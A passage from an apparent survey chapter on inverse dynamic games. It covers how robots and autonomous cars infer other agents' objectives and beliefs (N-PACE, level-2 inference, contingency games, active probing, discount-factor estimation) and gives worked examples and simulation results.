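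Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *PACE*, applied this idea to games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the full version of their N-PACE algorithm, which extends the idea to nonlinear games. Two agents, i and j, observe the whole state and each other's actions, and follow feedback strategies.

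N-PACE solves the game as Li and colleagues did, by repeating a linear-quadratic approximation until the trajectory converges. This produces a rule πʲ(s; θʲ, θⁱ) that gives agent j's action in state s and depends on both agents' parameters.

An agent i that assumes an informed partner would then update its estimate of θʲ by gradient descent:

θ̂ʲ ← θ̂ʲ − α (πʲ(s; θ̂ʲ, θⁱ) − aʲ)ᵀ ∇πʲ.

Here aʲ is the action that j actually took, α is the learning rate, and the gradient is with respect to θ̂ʲ. The mistake is in the term θⁱ, because j does not know that value and cannot be acting on it. N-PACE replaces it with θ̂ⁱ, j's current estimate of i's parameter. Agent i therefore has to keep θ̂ⁱ up to date as well. At each time step it does the following:

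1. Solve the game with its own true θⁱ and its estimate θ̂ʲ, and carry out the resulting action.
2. Solve the game again with both estimates, θ̂ⁱ and θ̂ʲ. This gives the action that i expects from j, and also the action that j expects from i.
3. Observe j's action and use the gap between it and the expected one to update θ̂ʲ.
4. Use the gap between i's own action and the one j expected to update θ̂ⁱ, just as j will.

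N-PACE also borrows Li and colleagues' shortcut for the gradient, which holds the final approximation fixed.

In round 1 on the line, suppose both agents know that the initial estimates are 3 and 6. Agent 1 sees agent 2 stop at 4 and correctly infers a goal of 3. It also uses its own position to repeat agent 2's calculation, (3 × 1 − 3)/2 = 0, and so knows that agent 2 has found the right goal too.

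Both updates use only actions and states that both agents can see. If the agents start from the same pair of estimates, they will have the same pair after every update, without exchanging messages. Soltanian and Zhang consider a common starting point realistic when there is a strong prior, such as a standard level of aggressiveness in driving, or when designers build the agents to work together. The agents may use different learning rules, but each must know the other's.

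A wrong guess about the starting point brings back some of the bias. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 started from 4 instead of 6, it infers a goal of 4, which is still much better than the 6 it would infer by assuming an informed partner. If it thinks agent 2 started from −2, it infers 7, which is worse.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that N-PACE's estimates converge in games where each agent's action is linear in its own parameter, as it often is when the parameter is a goal. The learning rate must be small and the behaviour varied enough, and measurement noise leaves a residual error unless the learning rate shrinks over time. Under these conditions, each agent's error shrinks independently of the other's, whereas the informed-partner assumption feeds each agent's error into the other's estimate, as in the table. They also state that estimates made under the informed-partner assumption can fail to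 converge whatever the learning rate. However, they prove only the weaker claim that the errors need not shrink at every step, and they do not construct a game in which the errors never vanish.

N-PACE accounts for the other agent's ignorance when it infers objectives, but not when it plans. Step 1, which produces the plan, solves the game as if agent j knew θⁱ. In the example on the line, agent 1 can predict that agent 2 will stop at 4. Agent 1's best reply would be to go to 2, but step 1 sends it to 1.

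### Three simulated tests

Soltanian and Zhang first simulated two agents landing a spacecraft together. A simulated human steers the craft's angle and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site. An autopilot controls the thrust and knows only the vertical position. With N-PACE, each agent learned the coordinate it was missing within the five-second game, and the craft landed closer to the site than with the alternatives. When each agent assumed the other already knew both coordinates, their estimates overshot and the craft missed the site.

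The second test was a lane merge in which the cars started with wrong assumptions about each other. Each car has a weight between 0 and 100 on keeping its distance, and a lower weight means a more aggressive driver. The true weights were 5 and 80, and each car initially assumed the other's was 100. Soltanian and Zhang then gave each car a wrong idea of the other's initial estimate, off by up to 70% in either direction. In all 50 runs, N-PACE still converged to the true weights and did better than the informed-partner baseline. It also did so in 50 runs with errors of up to 55% in the initial variance of the other car's belief, which determines how fast that car learns. With larger errors in the initial estimate, N-PACE began to diverge.

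The third test was an intersection with 300 random pairs of weights.

| Method | Collisions | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars know both weights | 0 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Each assumes an informed partner | 13 | 4.92 | 1.59 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 4.86 | 1.60 |
| Each plans for the worst possible partner | 2 | 6.23 | 1.65 |

The drop from 13 collisions to 4 is probably real, though the counts are small. Adding a signalling term, which rewards an agent for making its own weight easy to infer, removed the remaining collisions at two of three settings. The worst-case planner in the last row infers nothing, yet it collided less often than N-PACE without signalling. But it used 28% more control effort and crossed slightly more slowly. N-PACE was therefore safer than assuming an informed partner and smoother than planning for the worst case. All the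 cars in these tests were programs that learned in the way N-PACE expects, apart from the deliberate errors in the merge.

### Inferring misunderstandings from outside

A third party, such as a city planner studying traffic, may want to know why two cars got in each other's way. Suppose the observer sees the agents on the line stop at 1 and 4, and knows that both weights are 1. Using an ordinary inverse game, the observer infers a single pair of goals that explains both positions, g₁ = −2 and g₂ = 7. These goals fit the positions exactly, but both are wrong. When agent 2 discovers its mistake, the agents will move to 1 and 2, but the observer will still predict 1 and 4.

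More data from round 1 would not help, because the ordinary model has all the agents act on a single θ and has no parameter for what agent 2 believes about agent 1. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, call this approach level-1 inference. In their level-2 version, each agent i has its own list Θⁱ of its true objective and its estimates of everyone else's. Each agent solves the game its list describes and carries out its own part of the solution, so the observed trajectory combines parts of the solutions to different games.

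To estimate the lists, the observer guesses all of them, solves one game per agent, and keeps only that agent's plan from its game. It then compares the combined plans with the recorded motion and adjusts the lists by gradient descent, using a differentiable game solver as in ordinary inverse games. The games are independent, so the computer can solve them in parallel. The search may stop at a wrong answer, since the problem is non-convex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Khan and colleagues show the non-convexity with two sets of lists whose losses are 0.06 and 0.60. The set halfway between them has a loss of 0.40, above their average of 0.33.

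Khan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of level-1 inference. The bound depends on how much the agents' lists differ. Its derivation requires one shared solution to match every agent's whole solution, but the observer only has to match each agent's own actions. On the line, one pair of goals matches those actions exactly. The bound should therefore not be assumed to hold in every game, and a good level-1 fit does not rule out a misunderstanding.

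The main experiment is a simulated lane change. Two cars both want the lane whose centre is at 1 metre, but each may be wrong about the other's target. Over 64 runs with different beliefs, the cars changed lanes safely when their beliefs were correct and often deadlocked side by side when the errors were large. With intermediate errors, they deadlocked at first but eventually resolved it. The observer received positions with an error of 0.1 metres and used a sliding window of 1.5 seconds.

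In the run that Khan and colleagues examine closely, both methods eventually recovered the cars' true target, but only level-2 inference could also estimate the cars' beliefs. Early on, it wrongly put both beliefs at the centre of the road. This was still the initial guess, so the observer had learned little from the deadlock. When car 2 started to change lanes, the estimate of its belief quickly moved to the mistaken value that car 2 actually held. The estimate of car 1's belief never fully converged, because car 1's motion no longer depended on its belief once the cars had separated. The estimate did move far enough to show that car 1 expected car 2 to prefer the other lane.

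### When nobody knows the learning rule

N-PACE needs the other agent's learning rule, which Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge is often unavailable when that agent is a person. They point to work that trains models of human learning from data, and leave "learning the learning dynamics" as an open problem. Level-2 inference doesn't need the learning rule because it estimates the beliefs from scratch in each window. As a result, it can't use the information that a model of how the beliefs change would provide.

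Work on single learners shows how much an observer can infer from a known learning rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) recovers a reward function from an agent's successive policies by assuming that the agent follows the gradient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes a known learning rate. Suppose an agent alone on the line minimises (x − g)² by gradient descent and moves from 0 to 0.6 in its first step. With a learning rate of 0.1, its goal must be 3, so the observer can infer the goal long before the agent reaches it. With a rate of 0.2, the same step implies a goal of 1.5. The next step distinguishes the two cases, because the agent moves to 1.08 in the first and to 0.96 in the second. An observer can therefore estimate both the rate and the goal, as long as the agent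 follows the gradient.

A weaker assumption is that the agent has *no regret*: its average shortfall against the best fixed action goes to zero over time. Many learning rules have this property. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that an observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the latest one the learner took. No method can guarantee to recover the full reward, because a learner that soon settles on the best action gives no evidence of how good the others are. If the learner instead follows a quantal response with a known temperature, making worse mistakes less often, the observer can recover the rewards from how often it takes each action. These results are for one learner in an environment that does not learn.

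An observer who can pay the agents learns more. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a principal adds payments to the agents' rewards and watches how they respond. Suppose one agent gets 0.8 from action A and 0.3 from action B. A no-regret learner responds to its whole history, so it may switch to B long after the payments make B the better action. The principal therefore doesn't rely on when the agent switches, and keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as small as possible. The average payment for B ends up 0.5 higher than for A, which is the difference in utility. With several agents, the principal also sends signals that separate their learning problems. The method works for any no-regret rule, provided that the agents have no regret under each signal.

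*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds needed. For one agent with m actions, the number grows in proportion to m, where previously it grew with m³, so an agent with ten actions requires roughly a hundredth as many rounds. The paper also extends the approach to games with several stages. A marketplace that sets its own fees could use such methods, but a car at an intersection cannot pay the other driver.

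### Beliefs about beliefs

If agent 1 models what agent 2 believes about it, it could also model what agent 2 thinks agent 1 believes, and so on without end. On the line, with both weights equal to 1, agent 2's position works out as

x₂ = g₂/2 + b/4 + d/8 + e/16 + …

b is agent 2's belief about agent 1's goal, and d is what agent 2 thinks agent 1 believes about g₂. The next term, e, is what agent 2 thinks agent 1 thinks agent 2 believes about g₁. Each level counts half as much as the one before, so an error of one unit in e moves agent 2 by a sixteenth of a unit, and stopping after a few levels makes little difference. If both weights were 9, each level would count nine tenths as much as the one before, and even distant levels would matter.

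Each level of belief also adds computation. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), players measure only part of the state, and each further level adds n numbers to what a player must track, where n is the size of the state.

The methods end the hierarchy by assumption. N-PACE gives both agents the same starting estimates, so all the higher levels coincide. In a level-2 game, each agent acts as if everybody shared its own list. For unknown parameters, *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* suggests a short list of possible values with prior probabilities that both players know. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) instead defends stopping early because people and AI systems may hold only finitely many levels of belief. If so, a model with the same depth as the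 agent would be exact, but an observer would still have to find out that depth.

### More unknowns, same behaviour

With N agents and p parameters each, an ordinary inverse game has Np unknowns and a level-2 game has N²p. On the line, the observer must infer four unknowns from two positions, so a level-2 model can represent the true goals and beliefs but can't identify them. For example, agent 2's position of 4 fits a goal of 3 with a belief of 6, a goal of 6 with a belief of 0, or a goal of 2 with a belief of 8.

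Learning supplies some of the missing information. Agent 2's goal stays the same while its belief changes, so its move from 4 to 2 shows that part of its first position came from a mistaken belief. If the observer can assume that beliefs end up correct, it can infer the goal from the final position, and then the beliefs from the earlier positions. This is a reason to trust recent behaviour more than early behaviour. The inference fails when the agents stop learning while their beliefs are still wrong, as in a deadlock where neither car does anything informative.

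The ego agent's own actions also affect what it can learn. For instance, when both agents on the line have the same goal, a model with the wrong weight predicts agent 2 perfectly until agent 1's goal changes. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove that one model can predict better than another on the data a learner's own behaviour produces, yet adapt worse when the other agent changes.

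One paper compares four methods on twelve small games in which the opponents changed their behaviour during play. The method that best predicted the opponents' moves after a change, a Bayesian filter with fixed behaviour patterns, also lost the most compared with an ideal response, 207.8 points on average. The paper's own method, which keeps revising its behaviour patterns during play, lost 163.0. The opponents switched on a schedule or at random and did not learn from the learner's actions, so the result does not cover agents that adapt to each other.

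## Deciding and probing under uncertain weights

The ego agent has to choose one action at each step, however wide the posterior is. Suppose the robot at the intersection assigns a probability of 0.3 to the other driver turning left. A collision has a loss of 100, and yielding has a loss of 5 for the delay. The other driver's most likely goal is to go straight, and a robot that planned only for that goal would go ahead. It would then collide in 30% of such encounters, so going ahead has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, six times that of yielding.

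If the probability of a left turn is p, going ahead has an expected loss of 100p, so yielding is better whenever p exceeds 0.05. A robot that is 94% sure the other car will go straight should therefore still yield, because the best action depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

The threshold also determines which errors in the posterior matter, and calibration matters most for unlikely but dangerous possibilities. A robot that estimates a 3% chance of a left turn when the true figure is 8% goes ahead when it should wait, whereas one that estimates 30% when the true figure is 50% yields either way.

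Some decisions do need only a single number. Suppose the two agents on a line have g₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and agent 2's goal is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Agent 1's average cost is lowest at 1, halfway between its own goal and agent 2's average position. It would choose the same position if agent 2's goal were certainly the mean, 3. With quadratic costs and a known weight, agent 1 therefore needs only the mean of agent 2's goal. The mean is not enough for avoiding collisions, because their cost rises steeply only when the paths meet, and the average of two possible paths may be one that the other agent never takes.

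### Planning in expectation

An ego agent that *plans in expectation* chooses the plan with the lowest average cost over the posterior. It minimises

Σ b(θ) J¹(τ¹, τ²(θ)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ, b(θ) is the probability of each, and τ²(θ) is the plan of another agent with those parameters. The game therefore contains one copy of the other agent for every θ. Each copy minimises its own cost given the ego agent's plan, and the ego agent needs a plan that does reasonably well against all of them.

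Solvers can handle only a few copies, so a continuous posterior must first be reduced to a short list. Liu and colleagues cluster the samples from their network's posterior into two groups, one for each direction the other driver may take.

Probabilities affect costs and constraints differently. If the cost function penalises collisions, an unlikely left turn adds little to the expected cost. If avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, the plan has to avoid them under every θ with a probability above zero, so a 1% chance of a left turn restricts it as much as a 99% chance. A hypothesis missing from the list has no effect on the plan, so if the posterior drops one of its peaks, the plan becomes less cautious without warning.

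### Waiting for the ambiguity to resolve

Planning in expectation assumes that the ego agent will stay uncertain, although it will soon see whether the other driver turns. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) models an ego agent that expects to know more later. In its example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road, who will probably keep walking to the right but may turn back. A driver who plans for only one direction may end up on a collision course. A driver who allows for both directions throughout finds both sides of the road blocked and brakes hard. An experienced driver takes a foot off the accelerator and drives on, ready to pass on either side, because the pedestrian's direction will soon be clear.

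In a *contingency game*, the ego agent has a separate plan for each θ, but all the plans must use the same actions until the *branching time* t_b. The shared part is the trunk, and the parts after t_b are the branches. The ego agent minimises the same average cost as before.

In the intersection example, suppose the robot can slow down slightly, at a cost of 1, and see which way the other driver goes before it has to commit. It then yields only if the driver turns, which happens 30% of the time, so the plan costs 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 on average, half as much as yielding at once. But suppose there is a probability q that the driver's intent is still unclear at the branching time, and that the robot then has to brake hard at a cost of 20. The average cost becomes 2.5 + 18.5q, so yielding at once is better if q exceeds about 13.5%.

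Peters and colleagues' model includes both simpler approaches as extreme cases. If t_b is the first time step, the plans share no actions, so the ego agent must pick one immediately, which amounts to acting on a point estimate. If t_b is the end of the plan, the branches never separate, and the result is planning in expectation. In their simulated driving scenarios, contingency games closed the gap between these two approaches.

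Three simplifications turn the game into a mixed complementarity problem that ordinary solvers can handle. First, the model holds the ego agent's belief fixed until t_b and then makes it certain. Second, it takes t_b as an input, which the planner has to estimate. Third, it treats only the ego agent as uncertain, so each copy of the pedestrian responds only to the branch that matches its own intent, as if the pedestrian already knew how the car would react.

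In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, the planner solves the game again at every step with an updated belief. This corrects many errors, but not a branching time that is always too early. If a robot expects at every step to be certain half a second later, it may keep driving towards an ambiguous situation that never becomes clear.

An ego agent that plans around several other agents with a single branching time must assume that it will learn all their intents at once. If that time is early, it may commit while one driver is still undecided, and if it is late, it ignores what it already knows about the others. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times. In 100 simulated interactions where intents became clear at different moments, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%.

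### 1,500 simulated crossings

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of planner matters at the intersection. They simulated 1,500 trials with random starting positions for the robot, and the other driver was equally likely to turn left or go straight. They compared six planners:

- a planner that knows the other driver's goal
- one that plans in expectation over the posterior from their network
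- one that plans on the peak of that posterior
- one that plans on the maximum-likelihood goal, searching from a random first guess
- one that does the same but draws its first guess from the learned prior
- one that draws a single goal from the learned prior and never updates it.

The trials fall into three groups, based on what happens when the robot knows the other driver's goal. In the critical group, the other driver turns left and crosses first, so the robot has to recognise the turn and yield. In the second group, the driver turns left but the robot crosses first. In the third, the driver goes straight and the two cars do not get in each other's way. The table gives collision rates for the two groups with left turns.

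| Basis of the robot's plan | Other driver crosses first | Robot crosses first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Peak of the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random first guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, first guess from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| One draw from the prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the goal. The planner that knows the true goal therefore has a collision rate of zero by definition, and some of the collisions may have been near misses.

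In the critical group, maximum likelihood did hardly better than a fixed guess. Before the driver starts to turn, a wide range of goals explains the motion almost equally well, so the search can return nearly any of them. In one trial that Liu and colleagues describe, the robot inferred that the driver would go straight and planned to cross aggressively. Its estimate became correct once the turn was visible, but by then the robot could not avoid the collision. When the planner used the whole posterior, the robot gave both directions about equal probability at that stage, held back, and passed the other car on the left.

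Most of the improvement comes from the prior. The peak of the posterior is also a point estimate, yet planning on it cut the collision rate from about 17% to 0.78%. This is probably because the learned prior allows only goals near the two real destinations, so a slight turn is enough to move the peak from one to the other.

The evidence for planning with the whole posterior instead of its peak is thinner. The percentages correspond to 0 collisions with the whole posterior and 1 with the peak in 129 critical trials, and to 5 and 13 in 580 trials where the robot crossed first. The combined totals, 5 and 14, are suggestive. The trials also show a mechanism for the difference. When both cars reached the intersection at nearly the same time, planning on the peak made the robot overconfident, and both cars would accelerate and then brake together. This did not happen with the whole posterior.

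When the other driver went straight, the planner that used the peak of the posterior had the lowest costs. The planner that used the whole posterior had higher costs in several of these trials because it allowed for a turn that never came. Jain and colleagues add that its costs were also slightly higher in the critical group. Planning with the whole posterior adds a small cost in many trials to avoid a large loss in a few.

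Two features of the study favour the Bayesian planners. The test drivers chose their goals from the same distribution as the training drivers, so the learned prior was right. The test drivers also solved the game the robot assumed, and knew the robot's goal. Planning on the whole posterior also can't make up for information that arrives too late. The same planner still had a few collisions in the CARLA tests when it had no camera images.

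### Actions chosen to learn

In a contingency game, the branching time does not depend on what the ego agent does, so the ego agent has no reason to act to reveal the other agent's intent sooner. Peters and colleagues note that games which model exactly how the ego agent's actions affect what it learns are generally intractable. Approximations that use Gaussian beliefs are faster but unsuitable when the uncertainty is between distinct options, such as whether someone will go left or right.

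The two-agent example shows how much the ego agent's own behaviour can matter. After seeing agent 2 stop at 2 when g₁ = 0, the ego agent knows only that g₂ = 2 + w₂. Putting this into the equilibrium formula gives

x₂ = (2(2 + w₂) + w₂g₁)/(2 + w₂) = 2 + w₂g₁/(2 + w₂).

The last term is zero when g₁ = 0, so repeating that scene gives no information about the weight. The predictions move further apart as g₁ moves away from zero. For the candidate weights 0, 1 and 2, the closest two predictions differ by a sixth of g₁, which is 0.5 when g₁ = 3 and 1 when g₁ = 6. The average evidence from a reading grows with the square of this gap. With a sensor error of 0.5, one reading adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds between those two candidates when g₁ = 3, and 2 when g₁ = 6.

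Agent 1 can't change what it wants, but it can act for one round as if it had a different goal. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, developed this idea for games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader has a short list of candidate objectives for the follower and does the following:

1. Predict the follower's path under each candidate, as a mean position and a covariance at every time step.
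2. For each pair of candidates, add up the squared distances between the mean positions, giving more weight to time steps where the predictions are more precise.
3. Choose the actions that make the smallest of these sums as large as possible, so that no two candidates remain easy to confuse.

On the line, this rule would make agent 1 act on the most extreme goal allowed.

Ward and colleagues simulated two games, each with three candidate objectives for the follower. In a pursuit game, the follower chases one of three rovers, and the leader has to find out which. The optimised plan sends the rovers in different directions. In a driving game, an assistant suggests a trajectory along an L-shaped road to a driver who may go slower than suggested, follow it exactly, or go faster. They compared their method with a leader that moved at random, over 100 simulations. In the pursuit game, optimised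 actions brought the probabilities orders of magnitude closer to the true candidate than random actions did. In the driving game, the method had a clear advantage only after the first six seconds, partly because the edges of the road left less room for informative suggestions.

In these games, the leader only probes. Its objective contains the difference between the predictions and a penalty for abrupt changes in its actions, but no term for its own task. The method also assumes linear dynamics, does not prevent collisions, and does not account for a follower that tries to deceive the leader.

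In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have a robot probe a person's goal while it works on the task. They look for *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would choose different next actions. The robot searches a tree of its own possible moves and the person's likely replies, and scores each outcome for task progress and for how well the person's next action would distinguish between the candidate goals.

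In a simulated kitchen, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot tends to do jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching water. This leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another, so the robot learns more from their next action. The robot's work is usually useful even if it has guessed the wrong meal.

| Robot's method | Extra steps, on top of an average of 18.7 |
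|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating a belief without seeking informative actions | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain often did jobs the recipe did not need, so learning quickly is of little use if the robot neglects the task. The simulated person followed recipe steps from the same source that trained the robot's goal predictor, so the size of the method's advantage may not carry over to real cooks. In two trials with a physical robot, the method took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the others, but one of the researchers played the cook.

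The approach also works when the person wants to keep the goal hidden. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seeker robot lets the hider see it, which makes the hider run towards a decision point. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes next. On real robots, with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only closed the distance took 24 more.

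### Making one's own objective easy to read

An ego agent can also act so that others infer its objective correctly. In N-PACE, each agent already tracks the other's estimate of its parameters. Soltanian and Zhang use this to add a cost for being misread:

η‖θ̂ⁱ − θⁱ‖².

Here θⁱ is agent i's true parameter, θ̂ⁱ is the other agent's current estimate of it, and η sets how much agent i cares about the difference. Agent i can lower this cost because its actions change the estimate. Minimising it exactly would require predicting every later update to the estimate, and each update requires solving a game. Soltanian and Zhang therefore consider only the next update.

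On the line, suppose agent 2 wrongly believes that agent 1's goal is 6 when it is 0, and so expects agent 1 to stop at 5. For every unit of surprise, agent 2 changes its estimate by one unit. If agent 1 goes to 1 as usual, the estimate falls to 2. With the added cost, and with agent 2 expected at 2, agent 1 minimises

x₁² + (x₁ − 2)² + η(x₁ + 1)²,

where x₁ + 1 is the estimate that agent 2 will have afterwards. The best position is x₁ = (2 − η)/(2 + η). With η = 1, agent 1 goes to 0.33 and agent 2's estimate becomes 1.33. With η = 10, agent 1 goes to −0.67, past its own goal, and the estimate becomes 0.33. Exaggerating makes agent 1 easier to read, but it raises the ordinary part of its cost from 2 to 2.9 and 7.6 respectively.

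In Soltanian and Zhang's intersection test, this term cut N-PACE's collisions from 4 to 1 when η was 0.1 and to none when η was 1 or 10. The drop from 4 to none could be chance, but the agents' estimates of each other also became more accurate, especially with larger η.

The added cost assumes that an agent wants others to infer its goal correctly, and some agents may not. If agent 1 acts as though its goal were −0.6, and agent 2 believes it, agent 1 stops at 0.6 and agent 2 at 1.8. Agent 1's true cost falls from 2 to 1.8, while agent 2's rises from 2 to 2.88. Agent 1 gains from this modest deception, so an agent that reads a signal has to consider whether the sender would gain by misleading it. The cars in Soltanian and Zhang's tests did not have the option of misleading others, because their designers built honest signalling into the cost function.

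### What a probe costs, and who pays

A probe is worth something only if its result could change a decision. In the left-turn example, a robot that knew the other driver's intent would yield only when the driver turned, reducing its average cost from 5 to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.5, which is the most any probe could be worth. If the probability of a left turn were 0.9, the information would be worth only 0.5, because the robot would nearly always yield anyway. The information is worth most, 4.75, when the probability is 0.05 and the two actions have the same expected cost.

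Probing can also be dangerous. A robot could nudge forward into the intersection to see whether the other driver gives way. If the nudge raised the chance of a collision by one percentage point, the robot would lose 1 on average, and an increase of 3.5 percentage points would cancel everything it could gain.

The other agent may be worse off too. The table shows what happens on the line if agent 1, whose real goal is 0, acts on a different goal for one round and agent 2 responds. Agent 2 has a goal of 3 and a weight of 1.

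| Goal agent 1 acts on | Gap between the closest predictions | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no probe) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| −6 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Choosing 3 and choosing −3 are equally informative. An ego agent that counts only its own cost would choose −3, which moves agent 2 away from where it wants to be. An ego agent that counts both costs would choose 3, for a total cost of 9 instead of 13. A robot on the road faces the same choice, since it can often learn as much by slowing down and watching as by forcing another driver to react.

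A probing method can take the other agent's interests into account, as Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot does by preferring actions that are unlikely to hinder the person's goal. Ward and colleagues' method gives the follower's interests no weight. In their driving game, the assistant suggests the trajectory that best reveals what kind of driver it is dealing with, even if another would be a better way to drive. Somebody playing hide-and-seek has agreed to be outwitted, but a driver following an assistant's suggestions expects good advice, and a pedestrian hasn't agreed to take part. The limitations Ghose and colleagues list include their assumptions that people act rationally and keep the same goal throughout, but not whether people would accept being steered.

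These tests also provide little evidence about how people respond to probes, because simulated agents or the researchers themselves took the human role. A driver who recognises a nudge as a test might stand firm just to look aggressive, and the robot would then learn the wrong weight.

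## When agents do not play the assumed game

To infer a weight from behaviour, an observer needs a rule for how agents with given weights choose. If the rule is wrong, the inferred weights will be wrong too, because they are often the only part of the model that can adjust to fit the behaviour. In the example on the line, the observer who ignored agent 1 inferred that agent 2's goal was 2, when it was 3.

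*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) uses the example of a driver who waits to show how much the assumed decision rule matters. The driver wants to turn right while another car approaches, and each option has a safety score and a progress score between −1 and 1. If the other car speeds up, waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the driver responds to what the other car does and adds the two scores using weights that sum to one, waiting is the better choice only when the weight on safety is at least 0.39.

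Traffic psychologists also describe drivers who judge an option by its safety until it is safe enough, and then by how much progress it allows. For such a driver, the hidden number is the threshold for "safe enough". If the driver waits, we learn only that this threshold is −0.9 or higher, which is very little.

Suppose the other car slows down, so that turning would score 0.8 and 1, and the driver still waits. No positive weights can make waiting a best response, so under that rule it is a mistake. But a driver who judges each option by its worst outcome, whatever the other car is doing, would wait with any safety weight above 0.39, so under this rule waiting is informative about the safety weight.

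### Choices with errors

Observers can allow for mistakes by assuming quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. However, Virk and colleagues showed that observers cannot separate how error-prone an agent is from how much is at stake using choices alone.

Sarkar and colleagues warn that if a model allows for mistakes, any deviation can be explained as one, however wrong the model's utilities are. They therefore estimated the weights on safety and progress from three datasets of human driving, and trained a regression tree to predict the weights from features of the situation, such as the car's speed. This predicted drivers' choices significantly more accurately, whichever choice rule they used.

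*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models to find which rule fits people best, using recordings of 3,913 road users and 43,765 decision points at a busy intersection. In these games, a driver first picks a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory that carries it out. Each game covers the next five seconds, and a new one starts every second for each turning car. Drivers have no time to consider every trajectory the others might take, so the models let them consider only a few. Some models also limit how many steps of reasoning a driver makes about what others expect.

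The best-fitting model was a Nash equilibrium over manoeuvres with quantal errors, in which drivers consider one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre plus the extremes, such as the fastest and slowest. The ranking of the models depended strongly on the situation. These results are evidence that drivers roughly respond to one another when they decide whether to turn, but weaker evidence that the whole continuous trajectory is an equilibrium, as most inverse games in robotics assume.

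### Agents that look less far ahead

Most inverse games assume that an agent cares equally about every moment of its plan. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, add a *discount factor* γⁱ to each agent's cost:

Jⁱ = Σₜ (γⁱ)ᵗ Cⁱ(xₜ, uₜ; θⁱ),

where Cⁱ is the cost at time step t. With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With γ = 0.5, a cost ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as the same cost now.

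An observer who leaves out the discount factor γ can mistake a short-sighted driver who brakes late for a careless one. The driver chooses a braking effort u between 0 and 1, which carries a penalty of u² now and w(1 − u)² three steps later for any braking left undone. If w = 8 and γ = 0.5, the later penalty is weighted by 8 × 0.125 = 1, so the driver minimises u² + (1 − u)² and chooses u = 0.5. An observer who assumes γ = 1 infers that w = 1, an eighth of the true value. When a hazard is only one step away, the driver gives the later penalty a weight of 4 and chooses u = 0.8, but the observer still expects 0.5. An observer who does not fix γ in advance can recover both values from the two situations, since γ³w = 1 and γw = 4 give γ = 0.5 and w = 8.

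Armstrong and colleagues estimate γ along with the goals and other parameters, using gradient descent through a differentiable game solver. Averaged over their experiments, estimating γ reduced the trajectory error by more than 33% compared with the same program with γ fixed at 1.

The first test simulates two short-sighted delivery robots that cross paths at a crosswalk. In one representative run, the estimated discount factor γ was within 0.3% of the true one. However, changing the robots' discount factors hardly affected the equilibrium as long as the factors stayed similar and both above about 0.5. The team therefore added a small penalty for moving γ away from 1, which acts as a prior that agents are farsighted.

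The second test uses one scene of real traffic, filmed by a drone at an intersection in Aachen. Over about six and a half seconds, two pedestrians cross while one car tries to turn and another waits behind it. The method reproduced their paths better than the baseline at every noise level. Some error remained even without added noise, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute mainly to the method's open-loop plans and simple cost terms. Those faults may also distort the estimate of γ, because an extra parameter can improve the fit for reasons unrelated to foresight. Nobody knows how far ahead these four people were looking, so the estimate cannot be checked directly.

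In the third test, a robot car turned left among three cars that a traffic simulator controlled. It stayed more than 6 metres from all of them in 50 runs with different sensor noise. The test did not include a planner that fixed γ at 1 for comparison, so the result shows that the method works in a planning loop but not that inferring foresight made the robot safer.

### Why a small residual does not validate the game

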